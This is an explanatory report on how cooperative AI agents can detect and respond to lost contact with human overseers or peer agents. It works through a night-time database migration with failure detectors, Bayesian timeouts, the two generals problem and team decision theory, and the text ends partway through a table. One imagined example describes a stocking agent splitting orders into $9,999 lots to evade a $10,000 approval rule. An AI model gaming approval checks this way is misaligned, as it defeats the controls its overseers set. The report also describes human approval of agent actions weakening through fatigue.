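# How cooperative AI agents should act when they lose contact with overseers or peers

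## The agents, the people they answer to and the links between them

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, filling in web forms or steering a car. Most agents that do office and software work pair a large language model with ordinary software, which carries out the model's choices and feeds the results back to it. Companies have begun to run these agents in groups, with each agent doing part of a larger job. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) examines groups in which one organisation sets up every agent. It warns that even in this relatively orderly case, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

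Cooperative AI agents depend on contact with overseers and peers. An overseer is a person, or a system acting for one, entitled to approve, correct or stop an agent. A peer is another agent working on the same task towards the same goal. This contact runs over networks and often relies on people's attention, and both can fail. Driverless taxis have had this problem on public roads during outages in San Francisco and Wuhan. This report covers what an agent should do when contact slows, becomes patchy or stops halfway through a job.

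An agent can't count on somebody watching, because working unwatched is much of what people want agents for. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that the less a user watches, the more depends on the permissions, records and stopping points around the agent. They checked which of these controls an outsider could identify from 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. The agent's access to tools was clear in 40 documents and the monitoring of its actions in 37, but the location of a checkpoint was clear in only 6 and the way to recover from a bad action in only 2. Shi and DiFranzo picked documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have controls that they don't publish.

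### A database migration at night

Suppose a company moves its customer database to a new system overnight and gives the work to three agents. The copying agent copies the records. The repointing agent redirects the company's services (billing, logins, customer support) from the old database to the new one, one at a time. The checking agent compares the result with the original. An engineer must approve the final switch-over, which retires the old database and can't be undone.

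While the database is half-migrated, some services use the old system and some use the new one, which costs the company $400 an hour. Until the switch-over, the agents can do a rollback, which means undoing the completed steps to return to the earlier consistent state. A rollback costs $1,000.

Partway through the night, the engineer stops answering. Later, the copying agent and the repointing agent stop receiving each other's messages. Both are still running and can still read and write the databases, but nobody set up the checking agent to relay messages between them.

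### What each loss takes away

While the engineer is silent, they can't approve the agents' actions, correct them or stop them. The switch-over can't go ahead without the engineer's approval. The agents also miss corrections based on things only the engineer may know, for instance that the finance team has moved its billing run to 4 a.m. The ability to stop an agent is easy to forget because it is needed only when something goes wrong. Without it, an agent that has misread its instructions will go on carrying them out.

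How much harm this does depends on what the agent was about to do. Shi and DiFranzo argue that checks belong before consequential steps that are hard to reverse, because a check that comes after a payment, a sent message or a changed record "records consent too late". The migration's check correctly comes before its irreversible step, so the engineer's silence leaves the job stuck in an expensive, half-finished state.

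An agent that loses contact with a peer no longer knows how the peer's work is going or what the peer will do next. The repointing agent can't learn whether the copying agent has finished the billing records. Worse, it can't tell whether the copying agent has carried on, paused or started a rollback in response to the silence. If the copying agent clears records out of the new database while the repointing agent switches live services to it, customers can't log in, even though each agent's action was defensible on its own.

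Agents can run into this kind of problem even when every link is working. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary retailer whose forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles. The stock agent orders heavily based on current prices, while the pricing agent, working from the same trend, raises prices by 250%. When the consoles arrive, nobody wants them. The stock and pricing agents both had permission for what they did, but neither knew what the other was about to do. A dead link makes that harder to find out.

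Losing contact with an overseer and losing contact with a peer call for different remedies, and fixing one does not fix the other. Even if the repointing agent can prove that every record has arrived intact, it has no right to make the switch-over without the engineer's approval. If the engineer comes back and approves, the agent still can't tell what the copying agent is doing. The two losses also make each other worse. An engineer who is awake can phone around and pass on what they learn, so a broken link between agents is much easier to manage while the overseer is available.

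### How a channel degrades

Losing contact often means that the link has become a degraded channel, which still exists in part but delivers messages late, incompletely, in one direction only or not at all.

The simplest case is a complete loss of contact. In January 2026, NASA resumed its attempts to regain contact with MAVEN, a spacecraft sent to study the atmosphere of Mars, after a period when the Sun stood between Earth and Mars (NASA, 2026). Contact can also be lost over short distances and with working hardware. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, traced an outage of its DynamoDB database service to an empty entry in the internet's address directory, which its automatic systems failed to repair.

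A cut can also be partial, so that two groups of machines lose contact with each other while a third can still reach both. The machines then disagree about which of them are still up. *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) examined 136 failures in 25 widely used systems that spread work over many computers, and found that partial cuts caused 29% of the failures.

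A late message can lengthen a job by more than the delay itself, because other work queues up behind it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed a single message between agents and measured how much longer the whole job took. In a small demonstration system, a one-second delay lengthened the job by about 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, where several agents design, write and test software by talking to one another, the extra time averaged 59 times the delay. The median was 6.6 times, so a few very slow runs must account for much of that average, and the median is probably the safer guide.

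Loss means that individual messages fail to arrive while the link otherwise works. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately disrupted messages between language-model agents. In one case, a group had to identify two book titles, but the request to the search agent never arrived. That agent produced nothing, so the agents after it had nothing to work with.

A corrupted message arrives and looks fine but is wrong. Single-bit errors caused an outage of Amazon's S3 storage service in July 2008, according to All Things Distributed's *Root Cause* (2008). In an explanation quoted by Data Center Knowledge, Amazon said that a handful of messages between servers were still intelligible but contained wrong information about the system's state. The servers then passed this information on to one another. Amazon had protected customers' data with checksums, short codes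 that reveal whether data has changed, but had not protected these internal messages in the same way. Engineers had to halt all communication between the servers and clear the system's state before they could restart the system.

Agents that write to each other in ordinary language have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues removed three required pieces of evidence from a message but left it readable, and the agent assigned to verify the evidence accepted it. They also count repeated and out-of-date messages as faults. In the migration, an old "billing records complete" notice could do more damage than silence if it were delivered again after the copying agent had begun a rollback.

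A one-way failure lets traffic through in only one direction. Alquraan and colleagues describe a case in which a main server could send but not receive. Its heartbeats, the regular signals that show other machines that it is running, kept reaching the backup, so the backup never took over and the system hung.

Sometimes an overseer deliberately stops sending commands but can still receive reports. NASA JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter?* (2019) explains that engineers sent the Mars spacecraft no commands from 28 August to 7 September 2019, because solar interference might have garbled a command and a spacecraft might have acted on it. NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* describes a later pause in which the agency expected health updates on all but two days. The spacecraft had work to do during the pause, and engineers had spent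 months preparing them for it.

Saturation differs from the others because every message gets through, but the receiver has too many to deal with. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic checker, and the testers may have cared less because they weren't working on their own code. These caveats don't easily explain the decline over a session, though. An engineer who has already approved dozens of requests may be reachable but provide little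 oversight.

Few of these faults cut the link completely, so someone has to decide when a bad link counts as a lost one. In aviation, this depends on how long the interruption lasts. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) covers the command and control link between a remote pilot and an aircraft. An interruption puts the aircraft in a "decision state", and the link counts as lost only when the interruption has lasted longer than a set decision time. International standards for these links, in ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), became applicable on 26 November 2026.

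### One objective, several views

In this report, "cooperative" means only that the agents share one objective. The economist Jacob Marschak called such a group a team. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) chose to study teams before harder cases because they are "a particularly simple form of organization". The decision makers in a team share an objective but have different information. Radner (2018) places the theory of teams between the theory of individual decisions, which has a single decision maker, and the theory of games, in which players may have different objectives.

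Silence on a link should be interpreted differently in a team than in a game between rivals. A rival may bluff, withhold news or stay silent as a tactic, and a sensible player allows for that. Team members gain nothing by misleading each other, so if the copying agent falls silent, the repointing agent can rule out a deliberate tactic and consider faults.

Agents with the same owner are not necessarily a team. Reid and colleagues imagine one agent that keeps a shop's shelves full and another that limits the cash tied up in unsold stock. When the second agent starts requiring senior approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into lots of $9,999. These two agents are playing a game, even though they belong to the same organisation. The three migration agents are a team because they are all accountable for the same figure, the company's total cost for the night.

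A policy is a rule fixed in advance that determines what an agent does for each thing it might observe. "If the engineer has not replied within 30 minutes, redirect no more services" is one line of a policy. Fixing the policy in advance matters because agents that have lost contact with each other cannot agree on anything new but can still follow rules they agreed on earlier.

The theory compares policies by expected cost, which is the sum of each possible case's cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose the policy is to wait, and the engineer's silence lasts one hour with probability 3/4 and eight hours with probability 1/4. Waiting costs $400 in the short case and $3,200 in the long one, so its expected cost is 3/4 × $400 + 1/4 × $3,200, or $1,100. This is an average over many nights, and $800 of it comes from the long silence, which happens only one night in four.

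The remaining term is information structure, which specifies who knows what, and when, at each decision. In *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures*, Malikopoulos (2021) describes teams whose members all have the same information, and teams whose members receive each other's observations and decisions after a fixed delay, at regular intervals, or never. A slow link resembles delayed sharing, and a cut link means no sharing. These faults change the information structure, often in the middle of the job, but leave the team's objective unchanged. Corruption fits these categories less neatly, because an agent with a corrupted message is mistaken about what it knows.

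### What the agents face at three in the morning

By 3 a.m. the engineer is unreachable, two of the agents have lost contact with each other, and the company's bill is growing by $400 an hour. The agents can't tell a flat phone battery from a slow reply, so how long should they wait before they treat the engineer as unreachable? Which rules should the company have given all three agents before the night began, and could anyone have worked out the best ones? The repointing agent can still see the new database, so perhaps it can learn something from what the copying agent leaves there, and perhaps the copying agent should act with that in mind.

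The agents also have to choose whether to hold still, roll back or carry on with only the work they can still reverse. Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a fault sends it to a harmless state, and fail-operational if it keeps working through the fault, but stopping with a database half-migrated may not be harmless. The engineer approved the plan at the start of the night, and it isn't clear how much that approval still covers. When the link between the agents comes back, they may hold different accounts of which services have moved, and they will have to discard one. Agents built on language models can deal with any of this only if they notice that a message is missing.

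## How an agent can tell that contact has been lost

An agent gets no signal when a message fails to arrive. If the repointing agent last heard from the copying agent at 2:40, its only evidence is the time that has passed since then.

Engineers' simplest tool is the acknowledgement, a short reply confirming that a message arrived. The repointing agent sends "billing now uses the new database" and starts a timer, which it stops when the acknowledgement arrives. If the timer reaches a preset limit, called a timeout, the agent resends the message or concludes that something is wrong. But two agents with nothing to tell each other could lose contact for an hour without noticing, so each can send a regular message, called a heartbeat, even when it has no news. The receiver restarts its timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. An agent can also send a probe, a message such as "are you there?", and wait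 for an answer. Software that uses these arrivals and gaps to decide between "trust" and "suspect" is called a failure detector.

### A dead correspondent or a slow one

Suppose the repointing agent's timeout is 30 seconds. A copying agent that has crashed will be silent for that long, but so will one on an overloaded machine whose next heartbeat will arrive in the 31st second. A 60-second timeout has the same problem with a heartbeat that arrives in the 61st. Unless something guarantees a maximum delay, no timeout can distinguish a dead correspondent from a slow one.

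This can prevent agents from reaching an agreement. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers programs that must all choose the same one of two values, such as whether to keep or discard a change to a database. It assumes that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but may take any length of time. The programs have no synchronised clocks, and one may stop without warning. Under these conditions, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the programs will ever decide.

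The proof first shows that at least one starting position is open, meaning that either decision is still possible. The starting positions can be arranged in a row so that each differs from the next in only one program's initial vote. If every position had a settled outcome, a position bound for "keep" would sit next to one bound for "discard" somewhere in the row. But the program whose vote differs might stop before it sends anything. The others would then receive the same messages in both positions and decide the same way, which is a contradiction. Fischer and his co-authors then show that from any open position, the next message due can always arrive at a moment that keeps the outcome open. Repeating this step forever gives a run in which no program ever decides, even though every message arrives and no program stops, so the possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision.

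Such a run requires extraordinarily unlucky timing. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result doesn't rule out practical solutions, but that these need realistic assumptions about timing or weaker requirements, such as requiring a decision only with probability 1.

Chandra and Toueg took another approach to the problem in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996). They accepted that detectors make mistakes and studied how good a detector has to be, judging it on completeness, meaning that it eventually suspects every crashed program, and accuracy, which limits its false suspicions. Even a poor detector is enough if most of the programs keep working and it meets two conditions. For each crashed program, some working program must eventually suspect it permanently, and there must be at least one working program that no working program suspects after some point.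 In many practical systems, a timeout that grows after each false alarm can meet these conditions for long enough.

In Chandra and Toueg's procedures, a detector that is wrong all the time can stop the programs from deciding, but it can't make them decide different things. The programs treat a suspicion as a hint, never as proof that another program has crashed. Two programs may also suspect different peers at the same moment, so in the migration, the repointing agent can't assume that the copying agent shares its suspicions.

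### Setting the timeout for a heartbeat

A short timeout detects real failures quickly but raises more false alarms. The right length depends on what the agent does when the timer runs out. Chandra and Toueg compare their approach with Isis, a software toolkit that shut down any program it suspected had failed. Because a false alarm would shut down a healthy program, Isis needed timeouts close to the longest delay its users expected, and the version in use at the time waited more than 10 seconds. If a false alarm only slows the work down, the timeout can be closer to the average delay.

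In *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000) showed how to calculate this trade-off. They measure how long a detector takes to notice a crash, how often it raises a false alarm and how long it takes to correct one. They also found a flaw in the ordinary heartbeat timer, which starts when the previous heartbeat arrives. An unusually fast heartbeat therefore starts the next countdown early and makes a false alarm more likely. Their version instead numbers the heartbeats and gives each one a deadline set by the clock. The receiver suspects a crash if, for example, neither heartbeat 50 nor any later one has arrived by heartbeat 50's deadline.

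In one worked example, the detector must detect a crash within 30 seconds. On average, it must also raise at most one false alarm a month and correct its mistakes within a minute. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by an average of 0.02 seconds. Sending a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds, with a deadline 20.03 seconds after sending, meets these requirements. Three heartbeats could have arrived by each deadline, and the detector reports a crash only if all three are missing. Three losses in a row happen about once in a million checks, and a month contains about 260,000 checks.

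That arithmetic holds only if heartbeats fail independently, and real ones sometimes don't. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 failure detectors using machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. In one 24-hour recording, heartbeats arrived about every 10 milliseconds, and 99.9% of the gaps between them were no longer than about 67 milliseconds. Yet no heartbeat arrived from one machine for 219.7 seconds while it was still running, so any timeout shorter than that would have raised a false alarm.

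Waiting longer still greatly reduced false alarms from ordinary gaps. At ten heartbeats a second, allowing two seconds to detect a crash instead of a tenth of a second cut the lowest achievable false-alarm rate by a factor of more than 30,000. Sending ten times as many heartbeats cut false alarms by 99% when the limit was a tenth of a second, but did not reduce them once the limit was half a second. Wang and colleagues found no detector that was best in every setting.

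Some of the tested detectors report a level of suspicion that rises as the silence lengthens, and leave the user to decide what level to act on. This suits an agent with several possible responses. The repointing agent could send a probe at a low level, stop redirecting services at a higher one and consider a rollback only at a higher one still.

A healthy heartbeat shows only that a program is running. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that classical failure detectors treat a program as either up or down, whereas an AI agent's plan can fail while the software around it reports success. *MeshHeal* (2026) judges language-model agents by their work. It averages how far an agent's eight most recent results fell short, and gives an isolated agent another chance to qualify after every ten tasks. Its thresholds, like a timeout, must balance slow detection against isolating healthy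 agents. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a standard way for agents to report their own state. Zhou and colleagues' tests showed that a message can also arrive incomplete.

### An engineer who doesn't reply

People's replies vary much more than heartbeats do. Suppose the engineer takes 10 minutes to reply on average, and the reply times follow an exponential distribution. This means that if the engineer is awake and the channel works, the chance of still having no reply after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/10), or about 5% after half an hour. Suppose also that the agent starts by giving a 2% chance that the channel is down. A dead channel is certain to produce silence, so Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives:

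P(channel down | silent for *t* minutes) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × e^(−*t*/10))

Under this formula, the probability that the channel has failed rises to about 29% after 30 minutes and 89% after 60.

Unfortunately, the formula allows for only two explanations, a dead channel and a slow reply. It's the middle of the night, so add a 10% chance that the channel works but the engineer is asleep. That leaves 88% for a working channel and an engineer who is awake, and the formula becomes:

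P(channel down | silent for *t* minutes) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.88 × e^(−*t*/10))

As the silence continues, the last term approaches zero and the probability rises toward 0.02/0.12, so it never exceeds about 17%.

| Minutes of silence | Channel down, if sleep is ignored | Channel down, if sleep is possible | Engineer asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 30 | 29% | 12% | 61% |
| 60 | 89% | 16% | 82% |
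| 120 | Over 99% | 17% | 83% |

Sleep was five times as likely as a dead channel at the start, and it still is after two hours. Both explanations predict total silence, so more silence can't change that ratio. The agent needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

An agent can test the link separately from the person. Suppose the engineer's phone automatically returns a receipt for 99% of the messages sent over a working channel, and for none sent over a dead one. If a receipt comes back after an hour's silence, the channel is working and the engineer is almost certainly asleep. If no receipt comes back, the probability that the channel is down rises from 16% to 95%. The test must use the same route as the request for approval, because a receipt for a text message is little evidence that an approval website is working.

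If the engineer is asleep, the agent should sound a louder alarm or ask a colleague to take over, but if the channel is dead, it should try another route. A dead channel is also more dangerous in one respect, because the engineer may be awake and trying to stop the agent.

The agent can't tell from either diagnosis what the engineer wants. A sleeping engineer hasn't decided anything, and one behind a dead channel may have typed "yes", "no" or nothing at all. The agent therefore can't take silence as consent or refusal, and being 95% sure that the channel is down doesn't give it permission for the switch-over.

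The agent still has to stop waiting at some point. Suppose it has been told to roll back when its timer runs out. Rolling back costs $1,000 but ends the half-migrated state, which costs $400 an hour. Suppose also that if the channel is dead or the engineer is asleep, no reply will come before morning. With a 10-minute timeout, the expected cost of the wait and any rollback is about $489, mostly because the agent so often rolls back just before a reply would have come. The expected cost falls to $244 at 30 minutes and to its minimum of $224 at about 46. In this example, waiting too long costs much less than giving up too early, because the expected cost then rises slowly, reaching only $275 at two hours.

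A cheaper response shortens the best timeout. If the timer instead called a second engineer who could approve the switch-over immediately, at a cost of $100, the best timeout would be about 13 minutes.

### When only one side knows

The two ends of a link often have different evidence about whether it has failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a common case called "timeout-after-dispatch". An agent asks a server to do something and the server starts or finishes the job, but the connection times out before the reply gets back. The agent sees only a failed request, even though the server has a record of the action. If the agent simply tries again, it may repeat the action, for example by making a payment twice.

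The same thing can happen with the engineer's approval. Suppose the engineer approves the switch-over at 2:58 and goes to bed, but the approval never arrives. The engineer now believes the job is finishing, while the agent believes nobody has answered.

One-way failures also mislead the side that still receives messages, like the backup server that never took over in Alquraan and colleagues' case. An engineer watching healthy heartbeats from an agent could likewise believe that a stop command would reach the agent. Each heartbeat can simply include the number of the last heartbeat received from the other side. If the agent's heartbeats keep arriving but repeat an old number, the engineer can see that messages to the agent are getting lost.

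The side that discovers the fault may be unable to report it, because the report would have to cross the broken link. Each side therefore needs its own timer and a policy for what to do when the timer runs out. A lease, which is a permission that expires unless the overseer renews it, works this way. Without acknowledgements, a sender also can't tell whether its instruction arrived, so it has to plan for both cases.

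### Why more confirmations don't solve the problem

Agents can't reach certainty by confirming every message and then confirming the confirmations. The two generals problem shows why. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

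General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. B knows that A is waiting for it, so B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived. A must then acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Even if every message gets through, the generals never reach a point where both can safely attack.

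A cleverer exchange of messages wouldn't help either. Suppose some procedure guaranteed a joint attack after a certain number of deliveries, and take the smallest number that works. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the procedure guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the receiver must attack even if the message gets lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so a smaller number would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest. The number would have to be zero, but the generals can't agree on a plan without any messages.

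The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Each delivered message adds at most one level to what the generals know, so no finite number of confirmations can produce common knowledge. The generals still can't reach it if every message is sure to arrive eventually, as long as there is no limit on how late a message can be.

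A shared clock partly solves this problem because it makes the time common knowledge without anyone sending a message. If the company tells both agents at the start of the night to begin a rollback at 4 a.m., they can do it together even if the link between them is down. An exception such as "unless the engineer has approved" brings the problem back, because one agent may hear about the approval when the other doesn't.

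Most real tasks need only a good chance of acting together, not certainty, but players with separate interests may not achieve even that. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, studied two players who have to coordinate when only one of them learns the situation. He showed that they can behave very differently from players with common knowledge, even after many successful confirmations. *Faulty Communication* found that the problem persists with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

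*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) explains the reasoning with a version of the generals in which only A knows whether the enemy is unprepared. A sends the news and hears nothing back. Either the message or B's confirmation was lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, because a confirmation can go missing only if the message arrived. If A cares only about A's own division, and a lone attack would be very damaging, A doesn't attack. B can foresee this and so wants a further confirmation before attacking, and the plan fails.

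A team can avoid the unravelling because its members share losses. If A holds back when its message did arrive, B attacks alone and A loses too. Morris and Shin show that if messages are reliable enough, the team does best when A attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, even without a confirmation, and B attacks after receiving a single message. If the network loses 1% of messages, they succeed together on 99% of the occasions when the enemy is unprepared.

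This rule works for the migration agents only if each carries out its part even when no confirmation comes back, and only if an agent acting alone wouldn't do too much harm. With 1% of messages lost, the rule is better than doing nothing as long as the harm from acting alone is less than 99 times the benefit of a joint success.

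## The best joint policy when each agent sees only part of the situation

The two parts of the generals' rule for reliable messages make sense only together. B can sensibly attack after one message because A attacks without waiting for a confirmation. Team theory is the mathematics of choosing such rules together. Marschak started the field in 1955, and its central theorem is in *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955), a discussion paper later published in a statistics journal in 1962. *Economic Theory of Teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1972) is about how best to supply information and divide it among a team's members.

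### A team problem in four parts

Saldi (2017), in *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies*, builds a team problem from four parts:

- a state *x*, which chance determines and nobody sees in full
- an observation *y*ᵢ for each agent *i*
- a policy γᵢ for each agent, which turns its observation into an action, *u*ᵢ = γᵢ(*y*ᵢ)
- a single cost *C*, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions

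The team wants the set of policies with the lowest expected cost:

J(γ₁, …, γₙ) = E[*C*(*x*, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)]

E is the expected value. One possible observation is "no message for 30 seconds", so the plan includes a rule for a lost link from the start.

*On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2014) adds that the probabilities are common knowledge among the agents. The company can arrange this by giving every agent the same figures before the night begins. The basic theory also assumes a static team, in which no agent's action affects what another agent observes.

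The agents don't need to randomise. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) shows that a shared random signal, such as a coin toss all the members can see, doesn't lower the best expected cost a static team can achieve.

### A plan that no single agent can improve

Suppose the copying agent and the repointing agent lose their link halfway through the billing records, and each must either continue or stop. If both continue, the job finishes with no penalty. If both stop, the delay carries a penalty of 1. If only one stops, billing is split between the two databases, and the repair carries a penalty of 3.

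| | Repointing agent goes on | Repointing agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Copying agent goes on | 0 | 3 |
| Copying agent stops | 3 | 1 |

If both agents plan to stop, one going on alone would raise the loss from 1 to 3. The plan is therefore a person-by-person optimum, a set of policies that no single agent can improve by changing only its own. The team optimum, the set of policies with the lowest expected loss, is for both to go on, which has a loss of 0. An engineer who started with the plan to stop and tested changes to one agent at a time would not find this better plan.

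A team optimum is always a person-by-person optimum, since a plan that one agent could improve by changing only its own policy can't be the best. The table shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

An agent without a plan has to estimate the probability *p* that the other agent will go on. Going on then has an expected cost of 3(1 − *p*) and stopping has an expected cost of 1 + 2*p*, so going on is better only if *p* is above 40%. The other agent faces the same calculation, so each agent's best choice depends on what it thinks the other expects it to do.

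Game theory has the same difficulty. Yüksel and Saldi treat a person-by-person optimum as another name for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The table has two such equilibria. Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science's *What Is Team Reasoning?* presents the economist Michael Bacharach's point that game theory alone can't explain why it is more rational for both players to choose the better one. Team reasoning is an attempt to explain this, in which each player works out what the group should do and then does its own part.

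### Radner's theorem

Checking one agent at a time is much easier than checking every combination of policies, so it's useful to know when the easy check is enough. Radner's theorem gives an answer for static teams. In the version that Sanjari and Yüksel (2018) present in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, a set of policies is a team optimum if it meets four conditions:

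1. In every state, apart from a set of states with probability zero, the cost is convex and differentiable in the agents' actions.
2. No choice of policies can push the expected cost down without limit.
3. The expected cost stays finite when the policies change by a small enough amount.
4. The policies are stationary. Whatever an agent observes, a tiny change in its own action has no first-order effect on the expected cost, as long as the other policies stay fixed.

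A cost is convex if its graph is bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below it. A cost is differentiable if its graph is smooth, with no sharp corners. When the cost is both convex and differentiable, and the agents can adjust their actions freely up or down, a person-by-person optimum is normally stationary and therefore also a team optimum. If the cost is strictly convex, meaning that the bowl has no flat parts, there is only one team optimum.

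Suppose a better set of policies existed. Because the cost is convex, moving every agent a small step towards it would lower the expected cost straight away. Because the cost is smooth, the effect of a very small joint step is the sum of the effects of each agent's step alone. Stationarity makes each of those effects zero, so the joint step can't lower the cost, and no better set of policies can exist.

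Sanjari and Yüksel point out that the third condition rules out some applications, and that Krainak and colleagues later found conditions that are easier to meet.

The choice between going on and stopping fails the first condition. If each agent independently goes on with probability *t*, the expected cost rises from 1 at *t* = 0 to 1.8 at *t* = 0.4, then falls to 0 at *t* = 1. Moving gradually from the worse plan to the better one therefore raises the cost before lowering it, which cannot happen when the cost is convex.

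Smoothness matters just as much. Let each agent choose a speed *u* anywhere from 0 (stop) to 1 (full speed), with this cost:

2.5 × |*u*₁ − *u*₂| + 1 − (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2

This cost matches all four entries in the table and is convex, but it has a crease wherever the two speeds are equal. If both agents run at half speed, the cost is 0.5, and either agent would raise it by speeding up or slowing down alone. Every pair of equal speeds is therefore a person-by-person optimum, although the cost is lowest only when both agents run at full speed. Malikopoulos notes that person-by-person checks can fail for piecewise-linear payoffs like this one, which consist of flat pieces joined at creases, but that linear programming, a standard method for optimizing linear functions under linear constraints, can solve them. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* works through an example.

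Sanjari and Yüksel show that in a team with infinitely many members, the average cost stays the same when any finite number of them change their policies. Almost any plan then passes a person-by-person check, so passing it is little evidence that a plan is good. A company running thousands of agents probably has a similar problem, because one agent's change of policy hardly affects the total.

### When the best rules are straight lines

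The theorem is most useful when the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions (bell curves) and the cost is quadratic, meaning that it is built from squares and products of the actions and the state. The best policies are then linear, so each agent multiplies what it observes by fixed numbers. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan, 2014) finds these numbers by assuming linear rules, writing down the condition under which no agent can improve the result by changing only its own rule, and solving the resulting linear equations. The solution is the best of all policies, including nonlinear ones. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that finding the team optimum is computationally hard outside special cases such as this.

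Static team theory assumes that the agents' policies don't affect what anyone observes, and that the situation either stays the same or changes in ways the policies don't affect. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) describe these assumptions as the theory's main limits in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*. Parts of the migration break the first assumption, because the repointing agent can see what the copying agent has written to the new database. An agent may then be able to signal through its work.

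### Two agents and one morning rush

Some decisions in the migration do fit. Suppose both agents have to pause before the morning rush of logins. The rush starts at 6 a.m. on average, so the company gave both agents 6 a.m. as the default pause time. Let *x* be how many hours after 6 a.m. today's rush starts, with negative values for an early start. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the rush starts within an hour of 6 a.m. on about two days in three.

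Each agent makes its own forecast from the traffic it can see. The forecast is *y*₁ = *x* + *n*₁ for the copying agent and *y*₂ = *x* + *n*₂ for the repointing agent. The errors *n*₁ and *n*₂ are independent of each other and of *x*, and each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The agents then choose pause times *u*₁ and *u*₂, also in hours after 6 a.m., and the team pays:

(*u*₁ − *x*)² + (*u*₂ − *x*)² + *c*(*u*₁ − *u*₂)²

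The first two terms penalize the team when an agent pauses at the wrong time. The third, weighted by *c*, penalizes it when the agents pause at different times. *Multi-agent estimation and filtering for minimizing team mean-squared error* (2019) studies problems of this kind, which arise in self-driving vehicles and drones.

When the link is down, the copying agent knows only *y*₁. Half of the variance in its forecast comes from *x* and half from error, so its best estimate of *x* is *y*₁/2. Its best estimate of the other agent's forecast is also *y*₁/2, because the other agent's error is zero on average.

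Now suppose the repointing agent multiplies its forecast by some number *k*, so *u*₂ = *ky*₂. The copying agent's best reply is the *u*₁ at which the slope of the expected cost is zero:

2(*u*₁ − *y*₁/2) + 2*c*(*u*₁ − *ky*₁/2) = 0

Solving for *u*₁ gives:

*u*₁ = *y*₁ × (1 + *ck*) / (2 + 2*c*)

The two agents are in identical positions, so look for a plan in which both use the same *k*. This requires *k* = (1 + *ck*)/(2 + 2*c*), which simplifies to:

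*k* = 1/(2 + *c*)

The cost is smooth and strictly convex, so by Radner's theorem this is the only team optimum, and no cleverer rule can beat it.

To find what the plan costs, work out the average of each term when both agents use *k*. Each timing term averages (1 − *k*)² + *k*², and the squared gap between the agents averages 2*k*². The total is:

J(*k*) = 2 − 4*k* + (4 + 2*c*)*k*²

When each agent multiplies its forecast by *k* = 1/(2 + *c*), the expected loss is 2 − 2/(2 + *c*). For *c* = 2, the multiplier is 1/4 and the expected loss is 1.5.

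The agents could instead ignore their forecasts and both pause at the default of 6 a.m. (*k* = 0), which costs 2.0. Or each could pause at its own best estimate of the rush (*k* = 1/2), which also costs 2.0 when *c* = 2. If the link were up, both agents would know both forecasts and could pause together at the best joint estimate, (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/3. Each agent's error would then have a variance of 1/3, so the total cost would be 2/3, or about 0.67.

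| Weight *c* | Best multiplier, link down | Cost of best plan, link down | Both keep to the default | Each uses its own estimate | Link up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
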